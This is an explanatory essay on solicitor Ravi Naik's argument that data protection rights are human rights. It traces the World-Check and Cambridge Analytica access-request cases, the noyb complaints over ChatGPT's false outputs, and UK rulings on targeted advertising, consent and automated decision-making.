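# Ravi Naik on data rights as a means of holding algorithms to account

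## Naik's argument that data rights are human rights

Ravi Naik is a British solicitor who uses data protection law, which governs how organisations may handle information about people, to find out what companies and public bodies do with that information and to make them change their practices. He came to this field from human rights work. According to Rayner's 2018 profile in the Law Society Gazette, he interned at Reprieve, a charity that represents prisoners on death row, and then rose from paralegal to partner at the London firm ITN Solicitors. The Law Society named him Human Rights Lawyer of the Year in 2018, mainly for his work on technology companies' use of data, and he later co-founded AWO, a law firm and consultancy. Naik calls people's legal rights over data about them "data rights", and he has argued since at least 2018 that they are human rights.

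Most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and Parliament has since amended it. The GDPR covers personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names and addresses, and also inferences, such as an advertising system's guess that someone is pregnant. A controller is the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data. It needs a lawful basis to do so, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's interests do not outweigh. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or what they will buy.

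People have several rights against a controller. The right of access, in Article 15, lets anyone demand the data a controller holds on them and information about its use. The right to object, in Article 21, lets them make a controller stop certain uses, and this right is absolute for direct marketing. The automated-decision safeguards, in Article 22 and the articles that have replaced it in the UK, limit significant decisions made by a machine alone. In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) supervises controllers, and people can also go to court.

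### From the state to the company

Naik seems never to have set out his whole argument in one text. Parts of it appear in a newspaper article, interviews and evidence to Parliament. The Oxford Internet Institute says he has lectured at Harvard, Duke and Oxford and given a speech that Harvard published. He has also mentioned writing a paper for Harvard on gaps in legal liability, a related subject.

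Naik's argument, pieced together from his statements, starts with human rights law's origins as a restraint on governments. Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 obliges public authorities to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. A welfare claimant can therefore use the Act to sue a government department, but a Facebook user cannot use it to sue Facebook. Naik complained to Rayner in 2018 that people can assert their human rights against the state, but "there is no existing mechanism for telling the technological giants the same thing". He thought power had moved, and made the same point about legal aid on 2 July 2025, when he gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The state pays for people to bring cases against government because government has power over them, he said, but "I would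 question who has power now".

Data protection law partly fills the gap, because companies as well as ministries can be controllers. The person doesn't have to be a citizen, either. Naik told Rayner that the British framework made it "immaterial where the people are" and that what mattered was where the data was processed, which is how an American came to use British law against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. This is probably the best reason for calling data rights human rights, since people hold them simply as people, as they are supposed to hold human rights, whatever their nationality and whether or not they have ever dealt with the company.

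This is in some tension with his 2018 remark that no mechanism existed, but by 2024 he was treating data protection as that mechanism. In July 2024, David Carroll, who had been the client in the Cambridge Analytica case, interviewed him for *Data Rights in the Age of AI* (Carroll and Hendrix, 2024). Naik told him that one legacy of the case was a public understanding that an individual could "use the power of fundamental human rights to assert claims against companies".

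In a Guardian article in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, Naik called the regulation an "evolution" and said the "revolution" would come only when people used their rights. Under the right of access, a controller has to hand over the data it holds on someone only if they ask for it. They can then look for mistakes, inferences they did not know about, or uses for which the controller had no lawful basis, and dispute any of these, first with the company and then before the ICO or a court.

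By 2025 Naik had a shorter formula, telling the committee that accountability, transparency and redress were "for me, the model". He explained them by asking what a system is doing, who is using it, and what oversight there is before it is deployed and afterwards, as it changes. He also asked whether a regulator looking at, say, a welfare system has the skill to scrutinise it or will simply defer to it, and what effective remedy a person has if the system goes wrong.

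In practice the three overlap. Naik described cases in which his clients had sued for transparency itself, and suggested that an order to disclose the code behind a decision might be all the redress some people want. He has little faith that compensation changes how companies behave. He prefers the compliance order, which lets a court tell a controller to do something or stop doing it under the Data Protection Act 2018. He described this to the committee as an "area of human rights law", which shows how closely he links data protection and human rights. He pointed out that the Human Rights Act also allows remedies other than money, but only against public bodies.

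David Leslie, the other witness and a professor at Queen Mary University of London, had called transparency and accountability low-hanging fruit. Naik disagreed. He said it is hard to get regulators or courts to act, and that members of the public need a different kind of transparency than regulators do.

### The World-Check cases

In 2018 Naik's main example of how data can affect a person's finances was World-Check, a database that banks use to screen their customers. Thomson Reuters owned it at the time, and its former risk business, Refinitiv, later took it over. VICE's *Secret Blacklist Grows*, from about 2017, reported that 49 of the top 50 banks used it, as did British police and intelligence services. Inforrm (2016), a media law blog, gave estimates of about 2.7 million people and organisations on the list, including some 93,000 with supposed links to terrorism.

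Web crawlers collect public material, including blog posts and opinion pieces. Privacy International's *How not to do data-driven due diligence* explains that a human analyst then decides whether to file the person under a category such as "terrorism" or "organized crime". A bank that looks the person up sees the category and makes its own decision about the account.

Azzam Tamimi, a British-Palestinian academic and journalist, had been in the terrorism category since 2001. His profile described him as an "alleged suicide bombings advocate and extremist", and VICE found that it drew on conservative blogs and on websites that VICE called Islamophobic. In 2004 and 2005, while he was listed, Tamimi was helping the police and MI5 to win back control of Finsbury Park Mosque in London from hardliners. Between 2008 and 2014, three banks closed accounts belonging to him, his wife and his business.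 HSBC gave the couple two months' notice in a letter in July 2014, with no reason and no right to challenge the decision.

Naik, who was then at ITN, acted for him. Thomson Reuters at first told Tamimi that it held no profile on him. It later deleted the profile, paid him £15,000 and promised to tell him if it ever created another, and so avoided a claim for defamation and misuse of data. Naik said that Tamimi got redress only after asking for the information, and drew a general rule from the case: "Individuals need to have the right to inspect, correct and dispute inaccurate data."

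Naik also told Rayner about an animal rights activist who had released guinea pigs before a laboratory could experiment on them. World-Check had "inexplicably" classed her as a terrorism financing risk. Naik said this put her in danger from vigilantes and affected her credit score and access to financial services. Rayner does not name her. VICE interviewed Helen Luff, a catering assistant on the Isle of Wight, who may or may not be the same woman. Luff had served 100 hours of community service for a burglary conviction from her animal rights campaigning, and World-Check had listed her under "Terrorism" for nine years. Thomson Reuters told her twice that it had no profile on her, then produced one when she asked a third time.

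Thomson Reuters said in its defence that it gathered information from reputable public sources so that banks could meet their legal duties against financial crime. It told its customers to draw no automatic inference from a listing and to check any allegation with the person concerned. This defence is weaker because the people listed did not know about their listings. VICE saw profiles that instructed subscribers not to disclose them, or World-Check's identity, unless the law required it.

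Tamimi's case supports much of Naik's argument. A private company had described a man as an extremist for well over a decade, human rights law gave him no direct claim against it, and a request for his data led to a document that he could contest. But the request was not the only factor. VICE's reporters had unearthed the profile the year before his settlement, and the company also faced the threat of a defamation claim. Maajid Nawaz, a radio presenter whom World-Check had listed in the same category, won what his organisation called significant damages through defamation alone. Inforrm (2017) reports that Thomson Reuters also apologised in open court to Finsbury Park Mosque for listing it under terrorism, and agreed to pay damages, after the mosque's bank had closed its account. The mosque could not have used data rights, since only individuals have them.

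The request also did not extend to the banks, and Tamimi never learned why he had lost his accounts, although he did find out what the database held on him. Barclays and HSBC both subscribed to World-Check, but neither would say whether it had influenced their decisions. The closest thing to proof is Tamimi's recollection that an employee of the third bank, in Jordan, told him his name "was on a terrorism list of some sort". The bank's management denied this.

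People must also suspect that a profile exists before they think of asking for it. Global Data Review's *Former Guantanamo inmate sues Refinitiv over global risk database* noted that Refinitiv did not inform the people it listed. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller that gets someone's data from elsewhere to tell them, subject to exceptions. Two grandchildren of Serbian politicians, aged eight and 17, sued Refinitiv for listing them in its World-Check database as relatives of "politically exposed persons", the regulators' term for people whose office makes them a higher risk for bribery. Inforrm's *Law and media round up* (2026) records that they relied on Article 14, the right of access and the automated-decision safeguards, among other provisions. According to Beaver (2026) in *Refinitiv Settles Children's World-Check Privacy Claim*, the case would have been the first trial on data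 protection law and a database of this kind. Refinitiv settled, and the British court approved the terms on 20 April 2026. The company agreed to remove the profiles of four children, as O'Donoghue (2026) reports in *Refinitiv to delete politicians' grandchildren from its World-Check database*. No court has therefore ruled at trial on whether a database like World-Check complies with the GDPR.

### What the claim is worth in British law

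In the EU, data rights are human rights as a matter of law. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data, separate from the right to private life in Article 7. It expressly includes rights to access and correct that data. The EU's Court of Justice can strike down legislation that breaches Article 8, as it did in 2014 with a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications.

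The Charter no longer applies in Britain, which has left the EU. Naik acknowledged this to the committee, saying that data protection has an "elevated status" in Europe that it lacks in British law. Since the end of 2023, references to fundamental rights in the UK GDPR have meant the rights in the Human Rights Act. These include the right to respect for private and family life, from Article 8 of the European Convention, but not a separate right to data protection.

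People can still make access requests, and courts can still order companies to answer them, so the practical part of Naik's argument still holds. But data rights are less protected against Parliament than they were. In 2015, in *Vidal-Hall v Google*, the Court of Appeal refused to apply a section of the Data Protection Act 1998 that limited compensation for distress, because the section conflicted with Charter rights. A British court could not do that to an Act of Parliament on data protection today. It could at most declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, and the Act would stay in force.

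Naik has seen how exposed this leaves the rights. Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2024), in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, warned members of the House of Lords that a government bill would make it easier for organisations to ignore people's requests. The bill did not pass before that year's general election, but Parliament passed another, the Data (Use and Access) Act, in 2025. Harbottle & Lewis' *Technology Briefing* (2026) notes that since 5 February 2026 a controller answering an access request has had to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. The change is modest because British courts had already been reading the law in much the same way, but Parliament could make a larger one. The main check on Parliament is the EU, which lets data flow freely to Britain only while it considers British protection adequate, as Lawrence-Archer and Naik pointed out.

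Human rights law still applies to companies indirectly. Judges developed the civil wrong of misuse of private information from Article 8 of the Convention, and Naik told the committee that he had used it against private companies. Reed Smith's *2025 UK data protection cases overview* describes a judgment that drew on the same article in holding that the UK GDPR sets a "relatively high" standard for consent. In Britain, Naik's claim is therefore an argument about how courts should read the statute and how Parliament should treat it. His wording has become more careful. In 2018 he told Rayner, "Data rights are human rights," and said he wanted an international framework to back them. In 2025 he presented the idea to the committee as a premise: "If we take it as a given that data protection is a right".

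Another objection, which would apply even with the Charter in force, is that data rights belong to individuals, while profiling works by comparing people with one another. Nolan's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics discusses critics who question the central place of the individual in EU data protection law. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* argues that someone who refuses to use Facebook gains little, because everyone around them has joined and supplies the data to target them anyway. Luminate, a foundation that has funded AWO, wants collective rights alongside individual ones. Leslie made a similar point to the committee about inferences that sort people into groups.

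Naik did not take up the point about groups, but he has become more doubtful about how much individuals can do. He told the committee that the data protection framework was a strong safeguard "in theory", stressing "theory" because enforcing the rights costs so much and the ICO is so stretched. Discussing facial recognition in shops, he said it was unfair to expect every citizen to understand the technology and file objections to it, although in 2018 he had expected the revolution to come from people doing roughly that.

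## Using access requests to find out what a system holds

In March 2017 the journalist Judith Duportail asked the dating app Tinder for all the personal data it held on her. Naik helped her, as did Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a data scientist who was encouraging people to make such requests. By late September she had received 800 pages. According to *Tinder and me* (2017), an article from the European digital rights network EDRi, they included her Facebook "likes", her Instagram pictures, her education, how often she had connected to the app, and when and where she had started conversations with other users.

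Duportail had also asked for her "desirability score", Tinder's assessment of her, based partly on how often other users swiped right or left on her profile. Tinder gave her a long record of what she had done on the app but withheld the score, although it had given another journalist theirs. EDRi suspected that she got as much as she did because she was a journalist, since her friends who weren't journalists had less success.

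### What a controller has to hand over

Duportail made her request under older rules, which the GDPR replaced the following year. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a controller must tell people whether it is using their personal data and, if so, give them a copy. It must also explain its purposes, how long it expects to keep the data, who has received it, and where it came from if the person did not supply it. If the controller makes significant decisions entirely by machine, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. The answer is normally free and due within a month, or up to three months for complex requests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for the names of the actual recipients. The controller can give categories instead, such as "advertisers", only if it cannot identify the recipients or the request is unfounded or excessive.

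An access request should in principle reveal inferences too, since they are personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because an opinion about someone is information relating to them. But in 2014 it had held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration file were the applicant's personal data but the legal analysis was not. A company that wants to withhold a score can try to argue that the score is like that analysis. It can also argue that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, since the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others.

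Someone who gets an incomplete answer can write back and say what is missing, complain to the regulator or go to court. David Carroll tried all three. The ICO's *The role and powers of the Commissioner* explains that the British regulator can order a controller to comply with a person's request. A British court can also make a compliance order.

### Carroll against Cambridge Analytica

Carroll teaches media design in New York. Cambridge Analytica, which profiled voters so its clients could target them with political messages, boasted of holding up to 5,000 data points on each of more than 230 million Americans. American law gave Carroll no right to see his. But the company processed the data in Britain, where the Data Protection Act 1998 was still in force. That Act, not the GDPR, governed the whole case. In Democracy Now!'s *Meet the American Professor Suing Cambridge*, Carroll recalled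 Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, telling a House of Commons committee that the Act applied to him because the processing took place in Britain.

He sent his request through Cambridge Analytica's website on 10 January 2017. He was told to send £10 and proof of identity to SCL Elections, a company in the same group. On 27 March he received a spreadsheet, which the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2018) describes. The spreadsheet contained his name, address, date of birth, voter ID and election records from 2000 to 2014. It also gave, under the heading "Models", what purported to be his views on ten issues, including gun rights and immigration, with a score from 1 to 10 for how much each mattered to him. The company had predicted his party preference and how likely he was to vote in 2016.

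SCL had thus disclosed the kind of inferences that Tinder withheld, but not the data it made them from. It said that the data came from "reputable data vendors" and research partners, and that the recipients included political campaigns, non-profit organisations and commercial entities. Carroll's solicitors threatened to sue, and he complained to the ICO. When the ICO questioned SCL in September 2017, the company replied that Carroll had no more right to make a request than "a member of the Taliban sitting in a cave" in Afghanistan. In November it told the ICO that it did not expect to be "further harassed with this sort of correspondence".

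Carroll issued a claim in the High Court on 16 March 2018, with Naik as lead solicitor. Mr Justice Norris (2019) later recounted in *Green v Group Ltd & Ors* that Carroll wanted an order that SCL Group, SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica (UK) answer his request in full. He also sought documents showing how they had obtained his data and used it to profile him, but he did not ask for money. That weekend, newspapers published a whistleblower's account of how Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data, and on 23 March the ICO raided its offices and took its servers. Clients cancelled their contracts, and on 3 May a judge put the companies into administration, a form of insolvency in which outside practitioners run a company for the benefit of its creditors. This froze Carroll's claim, and no court ever ruled on it.

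The ICO served its enforcement notice on SCL Elections the next day. It reasoned that the company must hold more data on Carroll than it had disclosed, because it would have needed more to generate the profile in the "Models" section. Anyone who receives a score without the data behind it can reason the same way. The ICO also called the description of sources "wholly inadequate". It gave SCL 30 days to supply the data and state its sources, recipients and purposes, and warned that failure to comply was a criminal offence.

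The administrators neither complied nor appealed. The ICO had the servers, and SCL had no staff after 22 May. SCL Elections first pleaded not guilty, but changed its plea after the ICO argued that the company could have asked it for the data. Norris agreed with the trial judge that this was a strange situation. On 9 January 2019 Hendon Magistrates' Court fined SCL £15,000 and ordered it to pay £6,000 in costs and a £170 victim surcharge, according to ICO's *SCL Elections prosecuted for failing to comply with enforcement notice* (2019). The total was £21,170, which is why some headlines put the fine at £21,000. The Register's *Cambridge Analytica sister firm pleads guilty, fined £21k* (2019) reported that the judge found "a wilful disregard of the enforcement notice". But the sums ranked as unsecured claims against an insolvent company, so if anyone bore the penalty, it was SCL's other creditors.

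Carroll still did not have his data. He made a last attempt in the insolvency court, where he opposed the administrators' appointment as liquidators and accused them of bias against people with data claims. Norris ruled against him on 17 April 2019. He held that the administrators' job was to recover money for creditors, and that they could properly decide not to search 700 terabytes for perhaps 5,000 items about one man. He criticised them for not giving Carroll papers about their appointment, but held that no bias had been proved. Carroll told his backers on his crowdfunding page, *Take Back Our Voter Data*, that the judge had found bias but not enough of it. In a 2019 interview with GDPR.Report, he called insolvency the "ultimate loophole".

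Naik thinks the case achieved more than its outcome suggests. When Carroll interviewed him for Carroll and Hendrix in 2024, he said it had tested the enforcement of data protection law before the GDPR took effect, and had made the public understand that individuals can assert their rights against companies. It had also made companies and political parties more careful with data, he said, because they feared being sued. He saw this "Cambridge Analytica effect" in his daily practice.

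The case is a weak legal precedent. The ICO's notice and a guilty plea do not bind any court, and the one full judgment concerns insolvency and went against Carroll. The effect on companies is harder to judge. Naik is well placed to notice it, but the whistleblower's revelations came out within days of the claim and may well have frightened companies more. The case did establish that the ICO would act for a foreigner and treat a partial answer to an access request as a breach.

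### ChatGPT and a wrong date of birth

Cambridge Analytica had databases that somebody could have searched, but ChatGPT may have no entry to find. On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian regulator about ChatGPT, which had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. noyb did not name the figure, but Schrems confirmed to Fortune that it was him (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). He had asked OpenAI to stop the error, and the company told him that this was impossible. According to the complaint, OpenAI also did not disclose what data had led ChatGPT to the false date, or where that data came from.

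Naik discussed the complaint with Carroll that July, cautioning that he had seen only the redacted version. He compared it with the Google Spain case of 2014, in which the Court of Justice held that a man could make Google remove an old but accurate result from searches for his name. Google can find and remove the entry because it keeps an index, but OpenAI has no equivalent record of Schrems's birthday. In Naik's words, the inaccurate processing "happens anew each time somebody queries ChatGPT", and the answer may differ each time. He wondered whether anyone could demand the correction of "future hypothetical processing", and thought that the GDPR might not be well equipped for this and that the problem perhaps needed new regulation.

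OpenAI's alternative, as Naik understood it, was to block all information about the person. This raised the question of whether a company can meet a duty of accuracy by erasing data that someone has asked it to correct. Naik had put the problem to colleagues at AWO, and they disagreed. One possible view was that demanding corrections would be disproportionate if it made AI impossible to deploy in Europe, but Naik added that perhaps it should be impossible to deploy a system that cannot guarantee people's rights. When Carroll suggested that ChatGPT could take corrections from the people concerned, Naik pointed out that they could give it false information. He could, for example, tell it that he was six foot five and the best lawyer who had ever lived.

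His distinction between a stored record and a fresh answer describes the technical problem well, but the consequences may be less serious than he feared. The GDPR's accuracy principle applies to the use of data as well as its storage, and a regulator could order changes to the model instead of to a record. noyb asked for this in a second complaint, about a false ChatGPT output describing a man as the murderer of two of his children. It wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it stops producing such errors. It is unclear how reliably fine-tuning would correct one person's details.

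Regulators have so far issued general guidance but few decisions. In May 2024, a taskforce of EU data protection authorities said that warning users about unreliable answers was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The right of access may therefore extend to the model itself, depending on what someone can extract from it.

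The complaint about Schrems's birthday has moved slowly. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent him a further reply in June 2024, which noyb still considered incomplete. That September, the Austrian regulator decided that the case was not its alone to handle. By January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in the EU, and it was still pending at the end of that year. The murder complaint, which the Irish regulator is also leading, was still pending 20 months after noyb filed it. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over its management of ChatGPT, but a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final enforcement decision of its kind in Europe.

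Another Irish case better shows what a request to OpenAI produces. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how someone asked the company in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model. After the regulator intervened, OpenAI supplied the data it held on them and some information about training, but the person was still dissatisfied. OpenAI then explained that its training data is not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found theirs, but conceded that such a search would miss other information about them. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

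The regulator asked the person whether this was acceptable, received no reply, and treated the complaint as resolved. It therefore never decided whether a search for one email address satisfies Article 15. The case also complicates Naik's distinction, because training data is a stored collection that OpenAI could presumably search for a name as well. OpenAI would then have to separate the person's data from that of others with the same name, and the question is how much of that work the law requires.

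### What ordinary requests produce

Most access requests go to companies with conventional databases, and even these requests tend to disappoint the people who make them. For *Human-GDPR Interaction* (2022), Bowyer, Holt and colleagues recruited 11 people through contacts at Newcastle University, and ten completed the study. Each participant chose four or five companies, such as Facebook, Tesco or Spotify. The researchers interviewed them three times between December 2019 and April 2020, helped them read the companies' privacy policies, and gave them a detailed template for their requests. In total, the participants made 41 requests to 28 organisations.

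They got at least some data from 32 of the requests, and judged every one of the 32 answers incomplete. In 62% of cases the company left out data that its own privacy policy said it collected. What people most wanted was often what they did not get:

| Kind of data | Would value it | Received it | Judged it complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived (inferences and profiles) | 82% | 39% | 11% |
| Acquired from other organisations | 81% | 49% | 19% |
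| Information on how the company used and shared the data | 73% | 4% | 0% |
| Supplied by the person | 57% | 53% | 55% |
| Observed from the person's behaviour | 48% | 33% | 20% |

One woman received driving scores from her insurer, Direct Line, but could not tell how it had calculated them. Participants had 15 hopes of learning what companies inferred about them, and considered only one fully met. They trusted the company less afterwards in just over half of cases, and more in 14%.

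The sample was small and made up of people connected to one university. Nobody inspected the companies' systems, so participants could judge completeness only against privacy policies and their own expectations, and some of the data they found missing may not have existed. But they had more help than most people would, and several thought they might have given up without it. The results also match Duportail's experience. Access requests are fairly good at recovering what people have told a company, but much worse at revealing what it has concluded about them or who it has shared their data with.

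### Requests made for other purposes

Companies complain that some people request data they have no interest in seeing. A man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and sent the company an access request less than two weeks later. The company refused, arguing from public information that the request fitted a pattern. Greenberg Traurig's *First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* describes such evidence, including media reports and blog posts about serial requests followed by claims for damages.

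The Court of Justice ruled on 19 March 2026 that a controller can refuse even a first access request as "excessive" if it is abusive. According to Heuking's *Unreasonable requests for information may be rejected* (2026), the controller has to show that the person asked solely to create the conditions for a damages claim, and not to exercise their rights of transparency and control. *When access requests become abusive*, from datenschutz notizen, calls this a strict threshold that companies will find difficult to meet. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* notes that the Court also confirmed that a breach of the right of access can itself entitle the person to compensation.

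In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader limit on access requests as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. A controller could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". To treat a request as excessive, the controller would need only reasonable grounds for believing that it was.

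There is a fair case for some limit. A request is easy to send but can take days to answer, and people can use one to put pressure on a company or to fish for documents before a lawsuit. But people with a genuine grievance also have other purposes. An employee may want a record of their hours for a pay claim, and a patient may want medical notes to see whether a dentist was negligent. In 2023 the Court of Justice upheld a patient's right to a free copy in such a case, and said that people need not give reasons for asking. English law has taken a similar position since 2017, when the Court of Appeal held in *Dawson-Damer v Taylor Wessing* that a plan to use the data in litigation did not invalidate a request. The Commission's wording could put these requests in doubt, and the company holding the data would be the first to decide what the person's motive was.

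Carroll's request would be an awkward case under such a rule. The size of his legal team, two leading counsel and two juniors, suggested to Norris that Carroll wanted more than modest compensation. Norris found the explanation on Carroll's crowdfunding page, which asked for donations to a campaign to stop companies using personal data however they like. Carroll also wanted to see his data, so the Brillen Rottler test should not have stopped him. The Commission's version would have given SCL a better argument for refusing him than the one it made about the Taliban.

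## Objecting to profiling and contesting automated decisions

An access request can show people what a company has inferred about them, but the company can keep using the inference. To stop this, they can object to the use, dispute that they ever consented to it, or contest an automated decision based on the inference. AWO has fought Meta over the right to object and Sky Bet over consent. The leading cases on automated decisions are ones that Uber and Ola drivers brought in the Netherlands, not Naik's.

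### Objecting to targeted advertising

Tanya O'Carroll works on technology policy and human rights in London. According to Inforrm, Facebook was showing her ads about babies before she had told people privately that she was pregnant. In 2022 she sued its owner, Meta, to stop it using her data to choose ads for her, according to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*. AWO represented her. She asked for a compliance order rather than money. Naik later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the aim was "just stopping a system from operating in a particular way".

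The dispute was about whether targeted ads are "direct marketing". The right to object is absolute for direct marketing and the profiling behind it, but a company can refuse other objections if it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines direct marketing as advertising "directed to particular individuals". Meta argued that it aimed its ads at groups of at least 100 people, not at individuals. It also said no one could require a business to provide its services for free.

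The ICO intervened, which it rarely does, and said in a published summary that Meta was using O'Carroll's data for direct marketing and that she had an absolute right to object. Meta's argument about groups has some merit, since an advertiser buys an audience without knowing who is in it. But Meta puts each person in that audience because of what it has inferred about them, and a letter posted to a thousand named people is still direct marketing. The argument about cost is weaker, because an absolute right has no exception for expense and Meta could still have shown O'Carroll ads that did not depend on her data.

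Meta settled with O'Carroll on the eve of the trial, in March 2025, and agreed to stop targeting ads at her. Naik told the Law Gazette that she "effectively got everything she claimed for", but that the settlement created no legal precedent and Meta had not changed its view of the law. Inforrm, by contrast, wrote that the case had set a precedent for other users. Naik thought the ICO's intervention might have a bigger impact than the settlement. If Meta refused someone else's objection, that person could complain to the ICO for free, and he considered it "reasonable to assume it would uphold such a complaint".

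That assumption looks less safe now. In its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), the ICO promised only to "continue to engage with Meta". Meta was already considering a paid subscription for British users, as the blog Information Rights and Wrongs reported, and announced one that September. Users can pay from £2.99 a month to see no ads on Facebook and Instagram, or agree to targeted ads and pay nothing. The ICO welcomed the change because Meta would no longer impose targeted ads through its standard terms.

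Subscribers see no ads, which is more than O'Carroll asked for. But the GDPR requires companies to act on objections free of charge, so someone who wants untargeted ads without paying is in roughly the same position as she was in 2022. They could still object and complain to the ICO, which would have to reconcile the view it took in her case with its approval of the subscription.

Naik wants people to be able to refuse more than advertising. In July 2025, in answer to a committee member's question, he said that individuals should have a right to opt out of AI-driven data collection and profiling, and that companies should strip the person's data from the underlying model, not only from what the system shows its users. He also suggested that the law already prohibits some of the ways platforms recommend content. O'Carroll's case would not have established that even if she had won at trial,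 because a recommended video is not usually an advertisement. A user would have to rely on the general right to object, which the platform can try to override.

### Consent and the Sky Bet gambler

Meta's subscription makes consent the legal basis for targeting everyone who does not pay. AWO's other major advertising case shows how hard it is to undo consent once someone has clicked a button.

RTM is the courts' pseudonym for a former problem gambler who had an account with Sky Betting and Gaming. He claimed that the company had tracked what he did on its sites, built a detailed profile of him and sent him personalised marketing, which led him to gamble more and lose more. Press reports in 2021 described a Sky Bet customer, apparently the same man, who had obtained his profile through access requests and found that the company had marked him as someone to win back after he stopped gambling.

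The company replied that RTM had consented, and it had records of his clicks. In April 2017 he had clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. In July the company recorded him as having opted in to marketing. The following April, shortly before the GDPR took effect, he ticked boxes confirming that he had read and accepted new terms and a new privacy notice, and left his marketing preferences unchanged. RTM did not remember any of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the text go away.

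Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in the High Court in January 2025, using a three-part test. She considered whether he had actually understood and wanted what he was agreeing to. If he had not, his consent could still be valid if he had freely chosen to go without that understanding, as when someone decides not to read a privacy notice. The company also had to produce a minimum of evidence. She held that it had met none of these requirements. RTM had wanted the marketing, and perhaps even "craved" it, but his gambling problem had compromised his ability to choose.

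Collins Rice accepted that, under her ruling, a company could design its forms perfectly and still lack the consent of a customer whose addiction it knew nothing about. She derived the high standard for consent from the right to private life, which she took to protect a person's control over their own data. She was reading data protection law as human rights law, as Naik would like judges to do, but the ruling stood for only 15 months.

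On 21 April 2026 three Court of Appeal judges overturned the earlier ruling. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the lead judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something to signify agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court decides this from what the company and the customer communicated to each other and from the general nature of their relationship. It does not consider what was in the customer's mind or whether he was vulnerable.

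Warby relied mainly on the GDPR's definition of consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes, and therefore something they do. He also thought the High Court's test unworkable, because no company could be certain that a customer was not an addict or the victim of a blackmailer. He agreed that data protection is a fundamental right, but stressed that it is not absolute and that the GDPR balances it against the freedom to conduct a business. The company also won on procedure. RTM had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent, so the company had not had a fair chance to answer the point.

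The ICO, which had backed AWO's client against Meta, sided with the company on the main question this time. But the ICO and the company both conceded that a customer's gambling problem could matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected even that, so the company got a broader ruling on consent than it had argued for.

He did suggest other ways to protect vulnerable customers. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose, their consent might not count as "unambiguous". A court might also find that a company acted unfairly, and so unlawfully, if it used a customer's data when it knew or should have known that the customer's will was compromised. RTM's complaint of unfairness relied only on the company's privacy notices.

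A fairness argument could suit data rights cases well, because a profile is evidence of what a company knew. A bookmaker that has recorded every bet a man placed may struggle to claim that it could not have noticed his addiction. But Warby only raised this as a possibility, and RTM would probably need permission to add the argument so late. RTM's case has to go back to the High Court, where he can still pursue his existing claims of unfairness and breaches of other data protection principles. The Court of Appeal asked for further submissions on whether it should itself settle some of the questions about his consent.

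### Decisions made by a machine alone

Article 22 applies only when a decision made by a machine alone has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, such as the refusal of a loan. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* explains that a decision can still be solely automated if a human enters the data.

A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and get a human to intervene. It cannot make them sign these rights away, as Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues point out in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*.

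A company can try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. On that view, the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This ruling would be harder to apply to World-Check, because a human analyst assigns people to its categories.

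In February 2025, the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the person could not be expected to understand it, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Judith Duportail would have a stronger claim to her Tinder score today, although she would have to persuade a court that a dating app's score affects people significantly.

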